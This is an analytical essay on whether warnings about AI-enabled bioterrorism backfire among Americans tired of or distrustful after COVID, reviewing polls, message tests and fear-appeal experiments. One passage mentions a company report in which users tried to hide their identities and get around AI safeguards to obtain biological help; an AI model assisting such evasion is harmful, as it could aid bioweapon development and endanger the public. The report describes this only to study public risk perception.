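Most Americans still have confidence in scientists. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, published in January 2026, reports that 77 percent of adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87 percent in April 2020. The share was 90 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans. Among Republicans, it fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since. Pew did not ask separately about virologists, whose reputation COVID may have damaged more than that of astronomers.

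Trust in an individual can also keep changing years after he leaves office. Fauci, the government's best-known scientist during COVID, retired in 2022. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that confidence in him held fairly steady from early 2025 until April 2026, then fell from 55 to 50 percent by August, after he refused to answer questions at a Senate hearing. The timing suggests that the hearing contributed to the drop and that disputes about COVID can still lower trust in the people associated with it, though the survey could not isolate the hearing's effect.

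### Trust in the people who warn about AI

AI-bioterror messages come mostly from AI companies, AI safety groups and security officials, and these polls provide only indirect evidence of how much people trust them. Pew asked 5,111 adults how confident they were that various broad groups would act in the public's interest. Scientists and the military had similar ratings near the top, while business leaders and elected officials came last.

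The June letter's signatories include biologists, who belong to one of the most trusted groups in that ranking, and chief executives, who belong to one of the least trusted. The former security officials who signed are harder to place. Some readers may see Christine Wormuth as a military figure because she ran the Army, while others may see her as a political appointee. Pew's question was about motives, so a person who thinks executives put profit ahead of the public could still regard the head of an AI laboratory as an expert on what its systems can do.

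Trust in AI products is a poor measure of trust in the companies that make them. According to the KFF dashboard, few adults trust AI tools for reliable health information, but most people who have used them for this purpose do. Someone may rely on a chatbot to explain a rash and still suspect its maker of exaggerating a danger for commercial reasons. Others may distrust the chatbot's answers because they believe AI is dangerous.

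AI safety groups probably face a different problem. Many people have presumably never heard of them and would judge them by whoever introduces them or by the names on their letterhead. A respected messenger might remedy this lack of trust more easily than settled distrust. A pollster could test this by asking about the knowledge and motives of a named company, safety group and security agency, and offering "never heard of them" as an answer.

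The half of the public that does not trust the CDC cannot yet be assumed to satisfy the argument's first premise, because that distrust is relevant only if it extends to the people issuing the AI-bioterror warning.

### Whether distrust spreads

There is a reasonable case that distrust of health agencies extends to other messengers. Pew found that confidence in all eight groups it asked about fell between 2020 and 2023. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes research that treats the American decline in trust in science as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Most people with no trust in the CDC told SteelFisher and colleagues that they distrusted government generally, and that attitude could easily extend to a former official who warns about bioweapons.

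More recent figures show the same pattern. Trust in state and local health departments, which do not answer to Kennedy, fell by 14 and 12 points respectively as trust in the CDC collapsed. Annenberg also found that between July 2024 and August 2025, confidence in NASA as a source on how climate change affects health fell from 77 to 65 percent, and confidence in the Environmental Protection Agency on the same subject fell from 70 to 57 percent. Neither agency had issued mask rules or run the COVID vaccine campaign.

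Trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, according to a study led by Roy Perlis and described in Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026). Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, cited that study when a reporter asked him about falling trust in his agency. The article also reports that 34 percent of 1,002 physicians surveyed in March 2026 said misinformation often or very often led to a breakdown of trust with patients.

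The main evidence that distrust is specific to its source comes from after 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87 percent of adults were confident in their own health care provider in August 2026, compared with 88 percent in September 2024. Over the same period, confidence in the CDC fell from 72 to 61 percent, in the FDA from 73 to 59 percent and in the NIH from 74 to 61 percent. Pew's figure for confidence in scientists was 76 percent one year and 77 percent the next. If distrust of the CDC were spreading quickly to medicine and science, confidence in providers and scientists should have fallen too.

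Annenberg's researchers replied to Makary that most of the decline in the Perlis study took place during the pandemic and that trust in doctors has been fairly flat since 2023. In their own surveys from 2021 and 2022, between 82 and 87 percent of respondents were confident in their provider's information about COVID, which does not suggest a collapse even during the pandemic. Both sets of results can be right, because people may well trust the doctor they know more than "physicians and hospitals." The physicians' reports of conflict are also compatible with stable average trust, because a doctor who sees many patients can run into conflict often even if only a few of them are angry.

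Parallel declines in trust are weak evidence that distrust spreads from one institution to another, because a pandemic or a change of president can lower trust in several at once. To detect spread, researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether those who lost trust in the CDC later lost trust in other institutions. An experiment could test this more directly by giving some participants a reason to doubt the CDC and then asking all of them about an AI company's warning.

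The polls suggest that distrust of the CDC only sometimes extends to scientists. Republicans lost confidence in both during the same early years of the pandemic, which suggests a broad reaction to the people managing it. Democrats have since lost much of their confidence in the CDC but kept nearly all of their confidence in scientists. Their distrust seems to be directed at whoever is in charge, though it also extends to federal agencies that have little to do with disease.

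### Two skeptical readers

A Democrat might distrust today's CDC but trust virologists, while a Republican might distrust both. A pollster who asked only about the CDC would put them in the same category.

Many Democrats trust scientists but not the CDC. If 90 percent of Democrats have confidence in scientists and 34 percent trust the CDC, at least 56 percent must fall into this group. KFF's higher figure for trust in the CDC lowers that minimum to 35 percent. Republicans who lack confidence in both are less common than people might assume. Since 65 percent of Republicans have confidence in scientists, at most 35 percent can belong to that group. These limits are rough because they combine different polls and because "scientists" includes far more people than virologists.

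The Democrat doubts that the CDC's leaders are honest or independent, but she has no complaint about virology. She might dismiss a warning about AI and bioweapons from the health secretary but accept the same warning from the biologists who signed the June letter. Even then, if the remedy were to screen DNA orders and the health department had to enforce it, she might doubt that the department would do the job well.

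The Republican won't be impressed that AI systems outperform virologists on laboratory questions if he thinks virologists are incompetent, though the result may alarm him if he thinks they are skilled but dishonest. Senator Rand Paul has accused Fauci of covering up the possibility that COVID came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. A reader who accepts that accusation has little reason to trust a warning signed by virologists, but he already believes that people working with viruses can start a pandemic. The prospect of AI giving more people a virologist's skills could therefore frighten him more than it frightens the Democrat.

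He might also listen to a former Army secretary if he distrusts only health officials and scientists. If he also distrusts everyone else who has worked for the government, the letter's remaining signatories are mostly business executives, and he would have to trust them more than the public usually does.

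## Whether COVID's party divide carries over to AI-bioweapon warnings

Readers may also judge a warning by which party seems to be behind it. During COVID, Americans came to associate talk of pandemics with rules that Democrats mostly defended and many Republicans resented. If AI-bioterror warnings revive that dispute, a Republican could reject them even with no opinion of virologists or AI companies. Such a reaction would strongly support the argument's second premise, that tired or distrustful people treat a warning about AI and bioweapons as another pandemic warning.

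### How a question becomes a badge

Politicization happens when a person's answer to a factual or technical question becomes a sign of party loyalty. It usually begins when party leaders take different sides on something most voters know little about, and voters adopt the position of the leaders they already support. Once enough voters have done so, people can guess a stranger's party from their answer. It is then hard for people to change their answer even when the evidence changes, because someone who changes their mind about a virus may seem to their friends to have changed sides.

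In *Pandemic Politics*, the political scientists Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky argue that health does not naturally divide the parties. They think Trump made it divisive by tying the pandemic to his own political fate in an election year, and that ordinary citizens then put the good of their "team" ahead of the good of the country. They add that Democrats took the crisis as evidence of Trump's indifference.

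An AI-bioterror warning could become partisan in two ways. Listeners might connect it with COVID and react as they did then. Party leaders might also take opposite sides on AI, and voters could then split over the warning regardless of COVID. Only the first would support premise 2.

### Party differences in March 2020

The party divide over COVID appeared very early. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, surveyed 3,000 American adults between March 20 and 23, 2020, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. They asked 38 questions about behavior, worries and policy, and adjusted the answers for age, income, education, state and other characteristics. Democrats were 19 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have looked for information about COVID, 17 points more likely to be avoiding contact with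 other people, and 12 points more likely to be avoiding gatherings. Differences between richer and poorer people, or between college and high school graduates, were nearly always smaller.

The researchers also ran a statistical procedure that picks the most useful predictors of each answer from 87 possibilities. It picked being a Democrat for 31 of the 38 answers. The next most common predictor, having stopped at a high school education, was picked for 17.

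Republicans gave other answers that don't fit with simply fearing disease less. They were much more willing than Democrats to restrict international travel because of the virus, and more willing to tax imports. The parties did not clearly differ on restricting travel within the country. Gadarian and colleagues also point out that under Barack Obama, Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola but were less likely to get the swine flu vaccine. Many Republicans seem able to fear a foreign disease while disliking what health officials want them to do about it. They may therefore be receptive to warnings about terrorists ordering DNA, which have more in common with border checks than with vaccines.

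The survey provides weaker evidence about what caused the divide, and the researchers warn against treating their correlations as causal. Some respondents may also have answered to show party loyalty, with Democrats overstating their caution and Republicans understating theirs. If voters had learned their views from party leaders through the media, adjusting for how much right-wing news people followed should have narrowed the gap, but it remained. Perhaps Trump's statements reached Republicans whatever news they followed. The reversal over Ebola better fits the theory that voters follow party leaders, because it suggests people's worry about a disease depends partly on who is president.

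*Book Talk*, an event announcement from the think tank New America, lists quarantines, masks, distancing and vaccines as new points of conflict during COVID, and predicts that some divisions will persist in attitudes toward public health, research institutions and government. If distrust of public health now extends to anything biological, Trump voters should like AI-bioterror messages less than other people do.

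### A message test that included Trump voters

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that prediction. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and two partner organizations. They wanted to learn which warnings about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity).

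Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. On average, each respondent saw each message three or four times. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least, so a score near zero means that the two kinds of picks roughly balance. Unlike ratings, this method prevents respondents from giving every message top marks.

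Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons messages did modestly, while people tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to "a security-oriented worldview." If Trump voters had seen these messages as a return to COVID, they would probably have found them less appealing than other voters did.

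Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores only rank the messages against one another and don't show whether the weapons messages persuaded Trump voters. A voter who wanted to write to Congress after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as a voter who thought all 18 were nonsense. Trump voters may have preferred the weapons messages partly because they disliked the alternatives, such as messages about inequality. The researchers also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so they could not tell whether anyone's views had changed.

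The weapons of mass destruction theme covers nuclear and chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and a respondent who pictured a missile had little reason to think of COVID. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised the scores, noting that the test took place days before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, arrived on Netflix. They did not record attitudes toward COVID, so the data can't show whether people who resented the pandemic rules ranked the weapons messages lower. Older people and Trump voters also overlap, so age may explain part of the preference.

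The researchers' interests probably matter less for this result than for their main one. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and a skeptic may want someone else to repeat the test before taking that advice. But they had no obvious stake in how Trump voters ranked weapons. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners, left the weapons result out of its published summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*.

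The test is therefore evidence against the idea that Trump voters automatically react badly to warnings about AI and weapons, but it gives no evidence of how they would respond to a message that led with a pandemic.

### What people expect AI to do about pandemics

The Seismic Foundation had asked about pandemics more directly in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of all the areas in the survey, respondents expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. People with high incomes were even more optimistic about this.

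Biosecurity researchers might find the result alarming, since they were warning that AI could help cause a pandemic while the public expected it to prevent one. Perhaps their warnings had not reached many people. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers, because it put "biosecurity" and "pandemic prevention" into a single category. A person who has never heard of engineered viruses would probably take that to mean faster vaccines and better treatment in the next pandemic. Respondents expected AI to improve health care by a similar amount, which supports this interpretation. They could also have taken the danger seriously and still expected the benefits to be larger.

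Whichever explanation is right, respondents did not seem to find the subject of pandemics repellent, but they did find it unimportant. They rated biosecurity and pandemic prevention as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI. People with these views might react to a warning about AI bioterror with surprise or indifference, even if they feel no resentment about COVID. The combined figures are also weak evidence about American parties, because four of the five countries are European.

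### The Senate bill on DNA screening

If voters follow their leaders, the signals those leaders send about biological weapons matter. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen DNA orders. Earlier bipartisan bills included a 2023 bill on gene synthesis from the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Ted Budd. According to NTI, the House also had a bipartisan screening bill by November 2026.

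The sponsors presented their bill in terms of security and business. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), a press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office, Cotton calls American biotechnology too important "to fall into the hands of bad actors." Klobuchar warns about bioweapons and wants sellers to "know who their customers are." Neither senator mentions COVID, pandemics or AI. The bill would also have the Commerce Department write the rules, so voters who resent the health agencies would not have to trust them to run the program.

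Supporters then connected the bill with their own concerns. AEI, which leans conservative, presented universal screening as a way to protect American biotechnology and credited the Trump administration with speeding it up. Giovanni Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill as a response to AI lowering barriers for malicious actors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), the kind of public health center some Republicans might distrust, praised the bill for keeping the country ahead in biotechnology and making it more resilient to biological risks.

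Trump has also backed screening. He withdrew the Biden order on AI that had led to the government's first screening requirements, but in May 2025 he signed an order calling for tougher ones. AEI adds that his administration's AI Action Plan describes screening as a critical safeguard as AI changes the risks. NTI notes that the White House policy of November 2026 came 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order. Screening may therefore not have been among the administration's most urgent priorities, but the two parties' leaders have not taken opposite sides on it the way they did on COVID.

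Agreement among politicians is only indirect evidence about voters. Most Americans have probably never heard of the bill, so they can't have taken a cue from it. Because the sponsors left AI out of their announcement, a Republican who supports the bill may not have accepted a warning about AI. The parties could still divide over AI regulation in general. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that entrenched interests will portray AI risk as a moral panic or an excuse for overregulation. Such a campaign could turn Republicans against AI-bioterror messages even if their views on COVID played no part.

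At least one writer has already described the bill in terms familiar from disputes over COVID. In *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, Jon Fleetwood told his Substack readers that the bill would give the federal government control over the genetic sequences needed both to build pandemic viruses and to make vaccines against them. He stresses that this control would be permanent, even without a declared pandemic, and that organizations could face penalties of up to $750,000. He also refers to "purported viral genomes," wording that casts doubt on whether the genomes are real.

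Cotton's press release says the bill would keep dangerous material away from criminals, while Fleetwood's article says the same bill would give Washington more power in the next pandemic. The article shows that someone can connect DNA screening with COVID, but not how many people make that connection on their own.

### COVID critics who welcome the warnings

Connecting AI with COVID makes some people take the warnings more seriously. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays about risky virology for Biosafety Now's Substack, has long opposed dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or contagious to study it. He also faults researchers over COVID, writing that the bat coronavirus experiments in one grant proposal, which an American defense agency rejected, would have produced something strangely similar to the COVID virus. Whether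 such research had anything to do with the pandemic remains in dispute.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its AI systems that included five biological cases. According to Wain-Hobson, academics tended to play the cases down, while people with backgrounds in security or public health saw more danger. He disagreed with the academics, writing that "for once" a company with something at stake was "flagging up problematic cases!" He was especially struck that the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards, which he did not consider the behavior of conscientious researchers.

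Wain-Hobson's support for Anthropic had limits. He quoted a law professor who said that anyone calling for a global standards body, as Anthropic's chief executive had, should help fund one, and he thought this was fair given the company's soaring revenue. Evidently he could suspect the company of looking after its own interests and still believe its warning.

His distrust of other virologists may even have made the warning more believable to him. By his account, scientists dismissed concerns about catastrophic accidents in virology for more than a decade. He saw the same complacency when academics dismissed the Anthropic cases.

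*On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), a conservative column in the Washington Examiner, draws a similar parallel. The columnist, who describes himself as "not a science guy," compares recent technology headlines to "a previous science-driven, pandemic-causing tech disaster." He assumes that research caused the pandemic and gives this as a reason for ordinary people to speak up about AI. Because he discusses AI in general, his column is weaker evidence about bioweapon warnings than Wain-Hobson's essay.

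As premise 2 predicts, these two writers hear about AI and think of COVID. But the argument also requires that the connection make people less concerned, and it makes these writers more concerned. Two writers cannot show how common this reaction is, and one of them, a virologist who writes about laboratory safety every week, is not a typical member of the public. Still, anyone who shares Senator Paul's suspicion about the Wuhan laboratory could make the same connection.

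### Which frames bring back the divide

The fiercest party conflicts over COVID were about health orders and vaccination, so messages on those subjects are the most likely to revive them. Even a passing reference might be enough, such as the mention of vaccines in the June 2026 letter. Fleetwood based his case against the Senate bill on the same connection between synthetic DNA and vaccines.

A weapons frame seems much safer. Cotton and Klobuchar both used it, and the weapons messages in the Seismic test appealed more to Trump voters than to most other people. Emphasizing foreign enemies might strengthen the appeal, given how readily Republicans supported border restrictions in 2020. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory, run by Chinese nationals, that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. The discovery led to calls for tighter biosecurity, especially for measures against Chinese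 DNA suppliers.

Talking about risky laboratories also seems to work with some of the angriest critics of the COVID response. The title of Trump's 2025 order, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research," emphasizes laboratories, but the order also covers DNA screening. This gives people who worry mainly about laboratory accidents a reason to support screening. However, a message that blames virologists for COVID could reopen the party divide by alienating Democrats, most of whom trust scientists.

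Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for some AI-bioterror messages than for others. The earlier illustrative figure of 70 percent is probably much too high for a message about weapons and suspicious DNA orders. It might be closer to right for a message like the Axios column about a killer pathogen, but the Seismic researchers did not test such a message on people whose views of the pandemic they knew.

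## What counts as backfire, and how often fear messages cause it

The argument's third premise is that an AI-bioterror message leaves tired or distrustful people less concerned, or less supportive of safeguards, than they would have been without it. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since at least the 1950s, mostly about topics such as smoking and vaccination, and a few researchers have now tested warnings about AI.

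### How to tell whether a message backfired

A message backfires when it does worse than no message, so researchers need a control group that doesn't see it. Suppose support for screening DNA orders falls from 60 to 55 percent in the week after a group reads a warning, but from 60 to 52 percent among similar people who never read it, perhaps because of bad press about the Senate bill. The warning kept support 3 points higher than it would otherwise have been, though without the control group it would seem to have done harm. Assigning people at random makes it likely that the two groups were similar to begin with.

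Some experimenters compare a frightening message with a milder one instead. If the frightening message does worse, communicators have a reason to choose the milder one, but either message might still do better than sending no message.

A message that has no effect has not backfired, though researchers may miss a real effect in a small experiment. With 100 people in each of two groups and about half answering yes, they would miss a true difference of 10 percentage points about seven times in ten.

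Backfire can also be limited to one group. *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) cites an experiment in which appeals to save energy led households that were already very efficient to use more of it. A warning about bioweapons could similarly lose 5 points of support among Republicans, gain 5 among Democrats and appear to have no effect overall. However, researchers who keep dividing respondents by traits such as party, age and region will eventually find a group in which the message seems to have backfired. If they make 20 independent comparisons at the usual statistical threshold, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent effect even when the message affected nobody.

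A reader can dislike an article, even call it manipulative, and still finish it more worried than before. People can also find an argument compelling and become less worried. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a participant who rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero.

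### Why a frightening message might fail

One possible cause is reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. A smoker told to quit, for example, may light up partly to show that the decision is his. Hart and Nisbet cite research in which antismoking messages made people more inclined to smoke and antilitter messages made them more inclined to litter, plausibly because of reactance. During COVID, orders to wear masks and stay home limited people's freedom in ways that could provoke it. AI-bioterror messages should provoke less reactance because most readers don't have to give anything up, except among people who order synthetic DNA themselves or share Fleetwood's worry about government control.

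Fear can also make a warning less effective. The communication researcher Kim Witte explained how in her extended parallel process model, in which people judge a frightening message in two stages. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes it, they first ask how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They lose interest if it seems trivial, but if it seems serious, they become frightened and ask whether anything can be done. Their answer depends on whether they think the recommended action would work and whether they feel able to take it, which researchers together call efficacy.

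People who see a workable remedy try to avert the danger, which Witte called danger control, while people who see none try to get rid of the fear, which she called fear control. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, they may do this through reactance, so the two explanations overlap. Janis and Feshbach had described similar defenses in 1953. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes them, people stop paying attention, turn on the communicator, or forget the message and deny that the threat is important.

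A reader of the Axios column about a killer pathogen could easily end up in fear control, because she can't check DNA orders herself. The June letter proposes a remedy, but only Congress can adopt it, so to avoid fear control she would have to believe both that screening works and that lawmakers might act. If she doubts either, she may find it comforting to decide that the people warning her are hysterical.

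Witte's model explains why the column's reader might become defensive, but defensiveness is not always backfire. The column backfires only if she talks herself into thinking the danger is smaller than she previously believed. If she puts the column down and forgets it, she is no less concerned than someone who never saw it.

### What experiments on fear appeals have found

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by emphasizing danger. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the CDC favored them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considered them ineffective.

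The experiments mostly support the CDC. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. People who saw the more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions and behavior in line with its recommendations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of those who saw it scored above the comparison group's average. That figure would be 50 percent if the message had no effect.

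Tannenbaum and colleagues also sorted the experiments by the type of message, advice and audience, and found no category in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Messages that assured people they could take the recommended action, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without that assurance. The larger effect supports Witte's emphasis on remedies, but the positive effect without an assurance contradicts the stronger prediction that frightening people without offering a remedy makes things worse.

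High-fear messages did not work better than moderate-fear ones. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, they did 0.05 standard deviations worse, with a margin of error from 0.34 worse to 0.24 better. This is weak evidence on whether a terrifying message does more harm than a worrying one.

The benefits also lasted beyond the first day. Most researchers measured the effect on the same day as the message, but in 27 samples they waited more than two weeks and found an average effect of 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for messages that did not.

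These results come mainly from health messages. Only 13 samples involved the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. Many comparison groups saw a neutral or milder message, so those experiments did not compare a frightening message with no message. Results also varied widely, and some were strongly negative. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, those who saw the more frightening version of a message followed its recommendations much less than the others did.

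Trust in the messenger may matter more for AI-bioterror messages than any of the features that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed. They suspected that fear appeals from benevolent groups work better than those from self-interested ones, such as corporations, but most experimenters had reported too little about the source for them to check. An experiment that Fukada published in 1975, which they included, gives some idea of what they might have found. Fukada gave women messages about getting tested for syphilis, and varied both the credibility of the source and the assurance about the remedy:

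| | More credible source | Less credible source |
|---|---|---|
| With assurance about the remedy | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Without it | 0.58 | −0.19 |

Each figure is the effect, in standard deviations, of a more frightening message, and is based on 76 women. With so few participants, −0.19 could easily be due to chance. Still, that combination should worry an AI executive who describes a terrible danger to people who distrust him and offers them no way to avoid it.

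Peters, Ruiter and Kok have a less favorable view of fear appeals. Their review, *Threatening communication* (2013), included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and just six qualified. A more threatening message changed behavior only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and increasing efficacy helped only when threat was high (an effect of 0.71). They recommended using threats only after pilot tests had shown that the message increases efficacy. Writing on the site Sciencer in 2016, Peters attributed the long dispute over fear appeals to earlier reviewers not selecting studies rigorously enough.

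Peters and his colleagues were right to insist on measuring behavior, although they had only six experiments. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behavior, and its fear appeal did not affect how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

This criticism would matter to a campaign that wanted frightened readers to call Congress, but less to one that mainly wants people to take the danger seriously and support a law. The six experiments also don't suggest that threats usually backfire, since a threat that fails to change behavior may leave people as they were.

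### Backfire on political subjects

The best reason to worry about backfire comes from research on climate change. Hart and Nisbet showed 240 adults simulated news stories about how climate change might harm the health of various groups. The stories reduced Republicans' support for policies to limit climate change and widened the gap between the parties. This is close to what the third premise predicts, that a health warning will backfire in one party.

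Hart and Nisbet attribute the result to motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information in ways that protect existing views. They argue that Republicans who read an unwelcome story about climate change may look for reasons to feel little in common with its victims, such as how far away they live. Those Republicans then become less willing to support policies that would help the victims.

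Hart and Nisbet's experiment had only 240 participants, divided by party and by story, so each comparison rests on a small group. Climate change also already divided the parties. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether human activity was the main cause of warming had grown from 16 points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. DNA screening has no comparable history, and politicians from both parties support it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what could happen if the parties split over AI than of what happens now.

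*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another apparent backfire, in which Nyhan and colleagues used pictures of sick children to show the dangers of going unvaccinated, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. A warning about one danger had made people more afraid of another. By analogy, a message about engineered viruses might make someone more suspicious of vaccine laboratories, even if it also made them more worried about terrorists.

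The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler made backfire famous in 2010. When they told people that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction, conservatives became more convinced that it had. Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, covering 52 issues on which they thought backfire was likely, and found none. Poynter (2016) reported that in an earlier version, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, only the claim about Iraq's weapons produced backfire.

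Corrections also worked across the political spectrum. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that they significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

Wood and Porter corrected misleading statements by politicians, which is different from warning about something that has not happened. They also measured factual beliefs, while Hart and Nisbet measured support for policies, so both pairs of researchers could be right. A Republican might accept that AI systems can answer difficult questions about virology and still oppose a federal law on DNA orders. If an AI-bioterror message backfires, it may be more likely to affect people's views on policy than their beliefs about the technology.

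### Experiments on warnings about AI

Unlike the Seismic Foundation, a master's student at the University of Oxford included a control group in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The other participants read one of three articles about how AI could lead to catastrophe if bad actors misused it or humans lost control of it. One article was frightening, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

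The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk to human existence as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and only a third as many as in the control group rated it extremely low. Yet readers found this article less credible than the others. Many evidently doubted it but were persuaded anyway, and it might have persuaded more people if it had seemed more believable.

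All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences were not statistically significant. The student's analysis suggested that the hopeful article did well partly because its readers thought regulation would be effective, as Witte's model predicts. The student also noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. Increasing their concern might therefore do little to win their support for a law.

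The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses. There was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could also explain the results. The student reported averages, which could hide a bad reaction among people angry about COVID.

AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. It asked them how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, presented an argument, and then asked again. In the first round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The researchers left out the counterarguments in the main round of 500 people, where 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent kept them the same. The average estimate in that round rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

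The drop in the first round may not be backfire, though it looks like it, because the counterarguments gave people reasons to worry less and some may have found them convincing. Results from 40 people are weak evidence that communicators should leave out the other side, and speakers who hide a warning's weak points could lose credibility later.

Some of the changes in participants' estimates were also noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. As a check, the researchers included an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, presented as if it were a reason to fear for humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. This is a good reason not to rely on what people say they find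 convincing. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy."

The argument from expert opinion, that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5 percent, did worst of all. But participants' estimates were already higher, with a median of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent, so some of them may have lowered theirs toward the experts' figure. If so, they believed the message, so it would be odd to call that backfire. The 12 percent figure in the Axios column could similarly reassure a reader who had assumed that disaster was more likely than not.

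The largest experiments tested whether talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

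The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

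*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that warnings about extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention. The experiments also provide slight evidence about the argument's fifth premise, that one warning weakens belief in later ones. Seeing alarming headlines about AI did not reliably make people less worried about its other dangers. However, Hoes and Gilardi did not give participants a second warning later, or time to decide that the first was exaggerated.

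The illustrative figure of 70 percent looks much too high for the third premise. If we replace it with AI Impacts' figure of 15 percent and keep the other four premises at 70, the share of the audience for whom the whole argument holds falls from 17 percent to under 4 percent. Even the 15 percent includes people who moved only by chance. But AI Impacts did not look for people who were tired of pandemic warnings or distrusted the messenger, and those people might react worse.

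### A test that combines COVID with AI and bioweapons

None of these researchers tested whether reminding people of COVID changes their response to a warning about AI and bioweapons. An experiment with four groups could do this. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to read about the COVID restrictions and half to read about something unrelated. Within each half, a random half would then read an AI-bioterror message, and the rest would read a neutral article. Everyone would then say whether they supported mandatory screening of DNA orders.

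The researchers would subtract the message's effect without the reminder from its effect with the reminder. Statisticians call the result an interaction. These invented figures for support show two ways of getting an interaction of minus 10 points:

| | No reminder, neutral article | No reminder, warning | COVID reminder, neutral article | COVID reminder, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder cancels the warning's effect | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
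| The reminder makes the warning backfire | 50% | 55% | 50% | 45% |

Only the second row supports the third premise. To tell the rows apart, the researchers would also have to compare the two groups that saw the reminder.

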